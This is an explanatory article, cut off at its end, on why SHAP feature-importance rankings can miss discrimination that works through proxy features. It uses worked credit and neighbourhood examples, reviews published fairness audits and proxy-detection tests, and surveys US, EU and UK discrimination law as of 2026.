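# Why SHAP feature-importance rankings can miss bias that works through proxy features

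## What a SHAP ranking measures and what auditors infer from it

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a machine-learning model's predictions. For one prediction, such as an applicant's credit score, it gives each input column a number showing how far that column moved the prediction above or below the model's average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Data scientists usually use it to find out what drives a model, including models of lending, income and health built on tables of data. Some researchers and auditors also use it to look for discrimination. They check the score of a column such as sex or race, and if it is low, they conclude that the model, or even the data behind it, is free of bias.

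A protected attribute is a personal trait, such as sex, race or age, on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. Grau, Nápoles and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, distinguish two ways such a trait can affect a decision. In direct (or explicit) bias, the protected attribute itself influences the outcome. In implicit bias, unprotected features that look neutral but reflect prejudice influence it. The term does not refer here to unconscious attitudes. Their example is redlining, in which financial institutions treat residents of minority neighbourhoods less favourably. A lender that never records ethnicity can still disadvantage ethnic minorities by using applicants' addresses. An unprotected input that carries information about a protected attribute, as the address does here, is a proxy feature.

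### From the Shapley value to the ranking

SHAP takes its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out how the idea transfers to models: the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The share of feature *i* is

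$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* features, and *S* runs over every possible group of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The value function *v*(*S*) is the model's prediction when only the features in *S* are available. The square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* joins *S*. The fraction weights this change. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. The SHAP value is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature *i* arrives, taken over all possible orders.

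Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so the value function needs a rule for filling them in. Interventional SHAP ignores how the missing features correlate with the known ones, while conditional SHAP accounts for the correlation.

Two properties of the formula matter for an audit. The efficiency property means that the SHAP values for one person add up to that person's prediction minus the average prediction. The dummy property means that a feature receives exactly zero if adding it to any group *S* leaves *v* unchanged. Kumar and colleagues note that, under interventional SHAP, this applies to any column the model ignores. A nonzero score therefore shows that the model uses the column, but a zero score does not prove that the model ignores it.

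For a linear model the whole calculation collapses to one line. If the prediction is a constant plus a coefficient *b* times each feature *x*, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is

$$\phi = b\,(x - \text{mean of } x)$$

a result that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives for linear models with independent features. With interventional SHAP it holds for correlated features too. The reason is simple: in a sum, a feature adds the same amount whichever other features have already arrived, so averaging over the orders changes nothing.

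An invented credit score equals 400, plus 3 points per thousand of income, plus 5 points per year in the current job, minus 4 points if the applicant is a woman. Four people apply. On average, they earn 40 thousand and have spent 4 years in their current jobs. Half of them are women, so their average score is 538.

| Applicant | Income (thousands) | Years in job | Score | SHAP, income | SHAP, years | SHAP, sex |
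|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 30 | 6 | 516 | −30 | +10 | −2 |
| Woman B | 30 | 2 | 496 | −30 | −10 | −2 |
| Man C | 50 | 6 | 580 | +30 | +10 | +2 |
| Man D | 50 | 2 | 560 | +30 | −10 | +2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | | | | 30 | 10 | 2 |

For woman A, income contributes 3 × (30 − 40) = −30, years in the job 5 × (6 − 4) = +10, and sex −4 × (1 − 0.5) = −2. The three add up to −22, which is her score of 516 minus the average of 538, as the efficiency property requires.

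These values are local, meaning that each belongs to one person. To summarize the whole model, analysts usually average each feature's absolute values over the dataset, which *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes as typical. They drop the signs because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel, completely so in a linear model. Sorting the features by this average produces the SHAP ranking. In the example, income ranks first with 30, years in the job second with 10, and sex last with 2.

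### The audit inference

An auditor might see that sex ranks last, with a score close to zero, and infer that the model's decisions hardly depend on whether the applicant is a man or a woman. Because the model learned its decisions from past data, the auditor might also conclude that the data are free of bias against women.

In the table, the women's scores average 506 and the men's 570, which is evidence against the second step. Grau and colleagues reject this kind of inference, arguing that low importance for a protected feature does not justify ruling out bias in a dataset. The inference treats three separate questions as one.

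One question is whether the model uses the protected column, and SHAP is suitable for answering it. In the example, SHAP correctly shows that the model uses the column slightly. Being a woman lowers the score by 4 points, all else equal.

Another is whether the model's outputs differ between the groups. The condition that they do not is demographic parity: the output is statistically independent of the protected attribute. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) takes this as its definition of bias, and counts a model as biased if its predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. The size of a departure from parity is the outcome gap. For yes-or-no decisions, Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, write it as

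$$\bigl|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0)\bigr|$$

where $\hat{Y}=1$ is the favourable decision and *Z* marks the group. If 60% of men and 45% of women get a loan, the gap is 15 percentage points. For scores, the difference between the group averages serves the same purpose, and in the example it is 64 points. The sex column accounts for 4 of them and income for the other 60.

The remaining question is whether the data encode the group, meaning that someone could work out a person's sex or race from the other columns. In the example, income alone reveals sex, since both women earn 30 thousand and both men earn 50 thousand. Real data reveal the group less completely, but sometimes to a surprising degree. *Bias in vital signs?* reports that a model could distinguish Black from White patients by their vital signs alone, with an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.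 When the researchers matched the patients exactly on age, the AUC was 0.78. The data encode the group whether or not any model uses that information.

A SHAP ranking and a comparison of scores can disagree in either direction. Suppose the lender changes the invented model so that it adds 60 points for women instead of subtracting 4. The women now score 580 and 560, the same as the men, so demographic parity holds. Yet the SHAP value of sex is now 30 points in absolute size for every applicant, which ties sex with income at the top of the ranking. An auditor who went by the ranking would have cleared the model with the 64-point gap and objected to the one with no gap. There may be good reasons, possibly including legal ones, to object to a model that adds points for one sex, but they concern its use of the sex column, not a gap in scores.

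An outcome gap does not by itself settle whether a decision is unfair. Hickey and colleagues treat demographic parity as expressing one worldview, which they label "We're all equal", and contrast it with criteria that take the recorded outcomes as true and compare people who have the same outcome. They also point out that altering decisions at random can shrink the gap. Still, a ranking that omits the gap leaves out something an auditor needs to know before arguing about fairness.

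### The inference in published work

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) proposed that the standard definition of demographic parity is equivalent to the protected attribute's SHAP value having "a negligible magnitude". Their test compares the attribute's mean absolute SHAP value with a baseline, which they calculated after shuffling the race labels among the people in the data. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. They had no access to the tool, so they trained a substitute model on data that the news organisation ProPublica had published. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 in the substitute, against 0.01 for the shuffled labels, and they concluded that the model violated parity.

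This detection is reasonable evidence that the substitute uses race, though not that COMPAS does. The test is weaker in the reverse case, where race scores 0.01 and the auditor certifies parity. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the SHAP values of the protected column give an exact test of demographic parity for a linear model whose features are all independent of one another. The paper also gives a counterexample for dependent features. Independence is a demanding condition for real data on people, whose sex, age, job, income and address are usually related.

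Other researchers have turned this inference into an automatic rule. *LimeOut* (2020) ranks features with LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple linear model around individual predictions, and treats the model as biased if a sensitive feature appears in the top ten. *FixOut* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) extends the rule to SHAP. The user names the sensitive features, and the program lists the *k* most important features. If the list includes a sensitive feature, the program trains a replacement model that depends less on the sensitive features. If it doesn't, the program counts the model as fair "and no action is taken".

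Their experiments show that such a verdict depends on the explanation method and on which features are listed as sensitive. On a set of US mortgage records, four types of model that had passed as fair with LIME were all judged unfair with SHAP. On the Adult dataset, census records from which models predict whether a person has a high income, the user listed marital status, race and sex as sensitive. The replacement model relied far less on marital status, whose contribution fell from 2.57 to 0.16 in absolute size. But the contribution of "relationship", a column whose values include husband and wife, grew from 1.15 to 2.49, moving it from fifth place to first. The rule did not apply to this column because it was not on the list.

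The cut-off, *k*, is also a difficulty. Alves, Amblard and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data*, warn that a poor choice of *k* can keep sensitive features off the list and so hide unfairness, and they offer a procedure that picks *k* from the shape of the distribution of importance scores. The stated target of this line of work is process fairness, which concerns whether a model uses sensitive features to classify, not the outcomes. The rule addresses the right question under that definition, but a reader who sees only the word "fair" will probably take it to mean more.

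Medical researchers have used a variant that compares explanations between groups. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* reports that, for most of the top features, absolute SHAP values did not differ significantly between White patients and other racial and ethnic groups. The paper describes this result, along with similar correlations between feature values and SHAP values, as "reinforcing the fairness of our model's predictions". The invented credit score would do well on such a comparison because income has a mean absolute SHAP value of 30 for both women and men, even though it lowers every woman's score and raises every man's.

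Some who use SHAP in this way also warn about its limits. Hickey and colleagues, who worked at the credit-reporting company Experian, call a model "explicably fair" if an outside auditor builds a separate model to explain its scores and finds no difference between groups in the SHAP values of the protected attribute. They concede that this does not guarantee statistical fairness in general. Owen (2019), in *Detecting Data Bias Using SHAP and Machine Learning*, a tutorial from the software company Databricks, predicted the salaries of about 12,600 US software developers from 206 features. The model was a collection of decision trees, and gender came well down its importance list. Owen cautioned that gender might correlate with features the trees had used instead, which would partly mask its effect, and turned to SHAP for a clearer view. The SHAP values showed, as the list had not, that being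 female lowered the predicted salary by $1,320 on average and by as much as $4,260. But SHAP explains the same trees, so where the trees use a correlated feature in place of gender, the effect goes to that feature's SHAP value and gender's stays small.

### What SHAP answers correctly

SHAP is working correctly here. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) describes interventional SHAP as true to the model, meaning that it shows how the fitted function responds to its inputs and gives no credit to a column the function ignores. This is the right behaviour for a developer who wants to know which inputs drive a prediction, or whether a model relies on a column it should not use. But the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that when the same numbers are used in a fairness argument, dividing credit between a protected attribute and its proxies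 can be technically correct and still be "socially misleading about the true source of discrimination".

How much the ranking can help also depends on whether the model uses the protected attribute as an input. Auditors encounter both kinds of model. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used records of 376,211 emergency visits in Boston to train one model with race as an input and one without.

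In the model that included it, race made only a modest SHAP contribution, far behind the patient's main complaint and age. The researchers took this to mean that performance was driven by clinical presentation and demographics "rather than by race". But adding race had lowered the average predicted probability of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The share of admitted patients whom the model identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients. Licoppe and colleagues sensibly concluded that a feature of modest importance can still shift predictions across a large population, and they advise against including race in such models without first evaluating its effect.

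The SHAP ranking for the model without race has no score for race, and any information about race that reaches the model's predictions must come through the other columns. Removing the race column, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, answers the question of whether the model uses that column but leaves the other two questions open. This model identified 64.7% of the White patients whom the hospital admitted, compared with 53.5% of the Black patients and 48.9% of the Hispanic patients. The hospital admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients, which may account for part of the difference.

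## How an unprotected feature carries information about a protected attribute

Deleting the protected column doesn't remove the information that other columns carry about it. Suppose the lender in the invented credit example deletes the sex column and retrains the model to reproduce the same four scores from income and years in the job. The retrained model gives 3.2 points per thousand of income instead of 3, and every applicant gets the same score as before. Over an income difference of 20 thousand, the extra 0.2 points per thousand add up to 4 points, which replace the 4 points the old model deducted for being a woman. The gap between the women's and men's average scores is still 64 points.

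The same mechanism operates in real data, though less tidily. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out that if the outcome differs between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference, with or without the protected column. They use the term proxy capacity for how well someone could recover a protected attribute from one or more features. Tschantz (2022) introduced the term in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of competing definitions.

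### Single features, combinations and pockets

The simplest proxy is a single column, such as the address in redlining. In the Adult census data, almost everyone listed as "husband" in the "relationship" column is a man, and almost everyone listed as "wife" is a woman.

Several columns can also form a proxy together. Weerts and colleagues describe a boys' school that later began to admit girls. Having attended the school does not settle a person's sex, and neither does the person's age, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is a man. In an extreme case, each column alone reveals nothing at all. Imagine a town with two single-sex schools that exchanged roles in 2000:

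| School | Left before 2000 | Left in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| North | 100 men | 100 women |
| South | 100 women | 100 men |

Women make up half of North's former pupils and half of South's. They also make up half of those who left before 2000 and half of those who left later. An auditor who checks the school and leaving-date columns separately will find no association with sex, but the two columns together identify everyone's sex. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues, 2021) uses the same pattern, known as exclusive or, to show how a feature can be almost uninformative alone and still matter for predicting an outcome. The paper uses the term "synergistic information" for information that only the combination provides, and compares it to an encrypted message, which is unreadable without its key.

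In a more realistic example from Tschantz, the language a family speaks at home is a much better predictor of whether they are immigrants when the country they live in is also known. Tschantz also notes that capacity depends on the type of model. A linear model that adds a term for the school to a term for the leaving year cannot separate the men from the women in the table, but a decision tree can.

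A feature may also be linked to a protected attribute for only some people. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to anyone who had reached the statutory retirement age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Entitlement to free entry therefore indicated a person's sex exactly among people aged 60 to 64, but gave no information about it at other ages.

### Measuring the association

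Pearson correlation measures how closely two numeric columns follow a straight line. Cramér's V does a similar job for categories: it compares the count in each combination of categories with the count that independence would produce, and gives a result between 0 and 1. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature *X* reduces uncertainty about the group *Z*, on average:

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_x P(x)\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z\mid x)}{P(z)}$$

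It is zero when the two are independent and, unlike correlation, it picks up relationships of any shape.

Another approach is to train a classifier to predict the group from the inputs and report its accuracy or AUC. This works best for finding combinations of features that together predict the group, because the classifier can take all the columns at once. Weerts and colleagues suggest using the same type of model as the deployed one, so that the check can find any kind of relationship the deployed model could use.

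All these measures summarise the whole dataset, so they can miss a pocket. In the formula, *P*(*x*) weights each value by the share of people who have it. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population, and 1% of people have a certain value, of whom 82.6% belong to the group. The inner sum for that value is 0.91, which is a lot of information about each person who has it. Multiplied by 0.01, it adds only 0.009 to the total. Correlation can also miss a pocket because it measures a trend. If the pocket lies in the middle of a feature's range, the values above and below it cancel out and the correlation stays near zero.

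In the Adult data, relationship is an obvious proxy for sex, but averaging obscures how much it reveals about some people. Weerts and colleagues report a mutual information of 0.271 between the two. Their counts imply that the maximum here is about 0.64, rather than the 1 they give for the scale, so relationship removes about 43% of the uncertainty about sex on average. It removes nearly all of the uncertainty for the 45% of people listed as husbands or wives, and little or none for the rest.

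### The distributional proxy test

In November, Sharma (2026) proposed a test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that examines a feature's most revealing values instead of its average. Sharma works for Upstart Network, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has a commercial interest in the methods, including pending patent applications.

The test counts a feature *X* as a proxy for group *Z* if, in some region *R* of its values, the share of group members reaches a threshold *T*:

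$$\max_R P(Z=1\mid X\in R)\ \ge\ T$$

For a categorical feature, each category is a region. For a numeric feature, the analyst can sort the records and divide them into equal parts, such as tenths. With smaller parts, the analyst can detect a protected group concentrated in a narrower range of values, but will also flag more features by chance. If each part held only one record, the highest share would be 1 for every feature.

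The threshold depends on the size of the group. Let π be the group's share of the population. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid X\in R)}{P(Z=0\mid X\in R)} = B\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where *B*, the Bayes factor, is how many times more common the region is among group members than among everyone else. The analyst chooses a value of *B* and applies it to every group. Solving for the share of members gives

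$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

With *B* = 19, the threshold is 0.95 for a group that is half the population. For a group that is 3% of the population, it is 0.57/1.54, or about 0.37. If the analyst used 0.95 for every group, a feature would need a Bayes factor of about 614 to count as a proxy for the 3% group, but only 4.75 for a group that is 80% of the population. The test only finds values that greatly raise the odds of membership, so with the lower threshold, most of the people in a flagged region may not belong to the group.

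The test takes the highest of many estimates, so sampling noise pushes its result upwards. To offset this, Sharma used a cautious lower estimate of each region's share in the experiments. This reduces but does not remove the risk that one of hundreds of values passes by luck. Weerts and colleagues warn of the same problem in any wide search for proxies.

Lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose the estimate averages 0.9 for members of a group and 0.1 for others. A region where 95% of people are members then appears to be only 86% members (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86), and the test misses it. Sharma uses the same calculation to lower the test's threshold. This correction assumes that errors in the estimate are unrelated to the feature being tested, so it fails for ZIP code when the estimate uses addresses. This is a serious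 gap because ZIP code is the standard example of a proxy for race.

### Results on synthetic and public data

Sharma generated sets of 10,000 records in which a fifth of the people belonged to the group, and built three kinds of proxy. In the first, the share of members rises smoothly with the feature. In the second, it jumps for the tenth of records in the middle of the feature's range. The third is a yes-or-no feature whose revealing value applies to only 1% of people. The table gives the average results when the most revealing region has a Bayes factor of 19, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.826.

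| Proxy | Test statistic | Mutual information | Cramér's V | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Pocket | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.51 |

The test statistic stays on roughly the same scale for all three, while the other measures fall sharply for the rare value. This supports looking at regions, but the comparison favours the new test because Sharma defined each proxy's strength by its most revealing region, which is what the test estimates. The AUC column is also a weak stand-in for a classifier, because for numeric features it only ranks people by the raw value. A classifier that could isolate the pocket would reach an AUC of about 0.70. For the rare value, even the best possible classifier would reach only 0.52, since the feature gives almost no information about the other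 99% of people. All three test statistics fall slightly short of the threshold, so a proxy of exactly the required strength can go undetected. At a Bayes factor of 40, all three exceed it.

On the Adult data, with *B* = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female. It also flagged work in private household service, which 242 people did, 94% of them women. For race, it flagged some countries of origin, including Haiti and Jamaica for Black people, and China, India and Vietnam for people in the Asian-Pacific Islander category. It flagged Japan for that category too, since 58% of the people from Japan were in it, compared with just 3% of the whole dataset. Mutual information ranked "United States" above all these countries as an indicator of Asian-Pacific Islander race. That value is informative because it makes membership less likely, whereas the test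 flags only values that make it more likely.

Whether a feature counts as a proxy can depend on the choice of *B*. In census data on Californians' incomes, Sharma set *B* at 3 and found that having no high-school diploma was a proxy for the category "some other race alone", which made up 11.7% of the people. The cautious estimate of the group's share among those without a diploma was 0.29, just above the threshold of 0.28. With *B* = 19, the threshold would have been 0.72, and having no diploma would not have counted as a proxy.

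Removing education lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Sharma therefore suggests using a second model to adjust the feature's values, instead of removing the feature, so that its most revealing regions are less distinctive. At three settings of one such model, the adjusted column kept 51% to 89% of the AUC that education had added. The adjustment reduces what one column reveals, but the other columns together may still reveal the group.

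Sharma acknowledges that the test has the same limitation, since it examines one feature at a time. In the town with two schools, it would give 0.5 for both columns, which equals the share of women in the population, so it would flag neither.

### Capacity and use

High capacity does not show that a model discriminates. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, but a model that uses photographs need not treat people differently because of it. Proxy use is a model's actual reliance on a proxy feature. Both Tschantz and Weerts et al. treat it as a separate element that an audit has to establish in addition to capacity. A model may ignore a revealing feature because it does not help predict the outcome, or because other features predict the outcome better.

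In a linear model, the feature's coefficient indicates whether the model uses the feature. For other models, an auditor can change the feature's value for one person, keep everything else fixed and see whether the prediction changes. If the proxy is made of several features, the auditor must first work out which combinations of values correspond to which group, which is often difficult.

Changing one column at a time can also miss a feature's indirect effect on the score. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's degree subject. Changing the subject alone barely affects the score. But computing students start programming earlier, so an applicant who had studied a different subject would have a different amount of experience. Whether the model uses the subject as a proxy for gender depends on whether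 the auditor includes this indirect effect. Interventional SHAP excludes it and gives the subject a value close to zero.

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) define a proxy as a component of the model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and also causally influences the output. They showed that a standard type of optimisation can find such components efficiently, and applied it to two law-enforcement datasets. Their method can also allow for inputs that count as a business necessity.

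### When a correlated feature counts as a proxy

A feature needs more than a correlation with a protected attribute to be a proxy for it. Otherwise almost every feature would be a proxy, because most facts about people correlate at least weakly with race or sex. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race.

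A definition that Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve avoids this problem. Under it, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Among people of the same group, such a proxy would not help the lender predict who will repay. The sickle-cell test is not a proxy by this definition because it also predicts the disease within each race.

Sharma objects that the definition makes a feature's status as a proxy depend on the prediction task, so the same feature can be a proxy in one model and not in another. The definition also doesn't account for how strongly the feature reveals the group. A postal code that identified ethnicity almost perfectly would not count as a proxy if it also helped, even slightly, to predict repayment within each ethnic group. This objection is convincing if the aim is to find out what a model could infer about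 people, but less so if the aim is to explain why the feature is useful to the lender.

One way to test whether a feature is a proxy is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the feature's weight falls. Tschantz shows that the result can depend on the algorithm. If two features are identical, ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives each of them half the weight that either would get alone, so each looks like a proxy for the other.

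Khodadadian and colleagues score a feature's discriminatory effect as a product of three quantities. The score is zero if the feature is unrelated to the outcome, to the group, or to the group among people with the same outcome. A credit rating that differed between groups only to the extent that their repayment records did would therefore get a zero. This is reasonable if the records are fair, but if they reflect earlier discrimination, the measure doesn't count it.

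Credit scores are the main practical example of an accepted predictor. Sharma notes that they clearly differ between demographic groups, but that reviewers have agreed that using them does not amount to treating people differently by group. Sharma suggests that lenders calculate the Bayes factors of accepted features and use them as reference points when choosing *B*. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would also build past judgements into the threshold. A new feature could pass because it carries no more information about group membership than an old one that few people now question.

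Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct, and that a rule against every proxy would prohibit almost all classification. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds that U.S. law has no clear test for it either, and proposes comparing alternative models. Under this test, if two models predict loan repayment equally well and only one uses ZIP code, a lender should prefer the one that doesn't.

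### The law in late 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, recognised both. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July.

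The official commentary on the new regulation still mentions proxies. As quoted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, it makes neutral criteria unlawful only where they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. Under this reading of the Act, neither a high proxy capacity nor an outcome gap is enough to prove a violation. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) had already objected that rules against intentional discrimination are inadequate for AI, because developers do not deliberately design most systems to discriminate. A model can learn a proxy from past data without its developers intending it to discriminate.

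Despite the change, disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026), the change is likely to affect mainly credit cards, personal loans, car finance and some business credit.

Both the CFPB rule and state law are being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the CFPB rule. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, which it says pushes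 lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination under EU law requires no intent and can include using a feature with an "inextricable link" to a protected attribute. UK courts require an exact correspondence, so everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group. The retirement-age rule in *James v Eastleigh* met this standard because it disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible, but it has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. The countries that Sharma's test flagged would therefore probably not qualify, but "husband" and "wife" almost certainly would.

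If such a feature significantly influences the decision, the decision-maker generally cannot defend its use by showing that it predicts well. Using a feature that is only statistically linked to the group is usually assessed as indirect discrimination, where the decision-maker can still argue that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

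## Why a protected attribute can score zero while outcomes depend on it

When a proxy feature produces an outcome gap, the protected attribute's SHAP value may reflect the gap under one value function (interventional or conditional) but not the other, even for the same model and the same people. For some models, it reflects the gap under neither.

### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

Let *f* be the model, *S* the set of known features and *x* one person's values. The interventional value function is

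$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and the conditional value function is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the missing features. Interventional SHAP keeps the person's known values, fills in the missing ones from randomly chosen rows of the dataset, and averages the predictions. Conditional SHAP does the same, but uses only rows from people who share the known values. For example, if we know only that an applicant is 70, interventional SHAP combines that age with the jobs and incomes of people of all ages, including students, while conditional SHAP uses only the jobs and incomes of other 70-year-olds.

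The two agree when the features are independent, because a person's age then gives no information about the other features, but the two can differ a lot when the features are correlated.

### The neighbourhood example

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. In group 0, 80% of people live in neighbourhood *N* = 1 and the rest in *N* = 0. In group 1, only 20% live in *N* = 1. A lender's score is

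$$f = 0.3 + 0.4N$$

The data also include a column *Z* for the group, which the model does not use. The average score is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62 for group 0 and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 for group 1, so the outcome gap is 0.24.

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so the SHAP value of the group column is

$$\phi_Z=\tfrac12\bigl[v(Z)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(N,Z)-v(N)\bigr]$$

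Both value functions equal the overall average, 0.50, when no features are known. Under interventional SHAP, learning someone's group leaves the prediction at 0.50, because the method still draws the unknown neighbourhood from the whole population, half of whom live in *N* = 1. Learning the group also changes nothing when the neighbourhood is already known. Both brackets are therefore zero, so the group's SHAP value is zero. Neighbourhood receives the entire attribution, 0.4 × (*N* − 0.5), which is 0.20 in absolute value for everyone.

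Under conditional SHAP, learning that someone belongs to group 0 raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.62, because people in that group usually live in *N* = 1. The second bracket is still zero, so the group's SHAP value is ½ × 0.12 = 0.06 for members of group 0 and −0.06 for members of group 1. For a member of group 0 who lives in *N* = 1, the SHAP value of neighbourhood is ½ × (0.70 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.70 − 0.62) = 0.14. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

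| Person | Share of population | Score | Interventional: group | Interventional: neighbourhood | Conditional: group | Conditional: neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, *N* = 1 | 40% | 0.70 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Group 0, *N* = 0 | 10% | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.06 | −0.26 |
| Group 1, *N* = 1 | 10% | 0.70 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.06 | +0.26 |
| Group 1, *N* = 0 | 40% | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
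| Mean absolute SHAP value | | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.164 |

Interventional SHAP correctly gives the group column a value of zero, because the model ignores that column. But the zero is not evidence about the gap between groups, which would be 0.24 whether or not anyone had recorded the group.

Conditional SHAP detects the dependence but understates it. The SHAP value for group differs by 0.12 between the two groups, half the outcome gap, because the group column gets credit only when it is added before neighbourhood. Group still ranks below neighbourhood, at 0.06 against 0.164. The figures would change again if the dataset recorded neighbourhood twice, because conditional SHAP divides credit among duplicate columns.

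### Which value function common software estimates

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the known and missing features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional value function. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by how they remove features. The table shows some of the best known.

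| Algorithm | Type of model | Value function it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any | Interventional |
| LinearSHAP | Linear | Interventional |
| DeepSHAP | Neural network | Interventional |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Decision trees | Interventional |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Decision trees | Conditional, approximately |
| Correlated LinearSHAP | Linear | Conditional, assuming normally distributed features |
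| FastSHAP | Any | Conditional, using a second model |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs special care because many models of tabular data are collections of decision trees. It estimates the conditional value function from the number of training examples that went down each branch. As Kumar and colleagues point out, the trees hold no information about columns they don't use, so the algorithm assigns those columns zero. In the neighbourhood example, a tree with a single split on *N* would yield 0 for group and 0.20 for neighbourhood, the same as under interventional SHAP. An auditor who chose this algorithm because it is "conditional" would therefore not get the 0.06.

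An analyst can easily choose between the two tree algorithms without realizing it. According to the SHAP package's documentation, the tree explainer has, by default since version 0.47, used the interventional method if the analyst supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent method otherwise. Both methods give a score of zero to a protected column that no tree uses.

### When a zero does establish parity

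There is a case in which the audit inference is valid. The exact test for linear models that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* includes comes from an earlier paper by Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), *Beyond Demographic Parity*. Their lemma concerns a linear model whose features are all independent of one another and include the protected attribute *Z*, which takes at least two values in the data. Under these conditions,

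$$\phi_Z = 0 \text{ for everyone} \iff f(X) \text{ is independent of } Z$$

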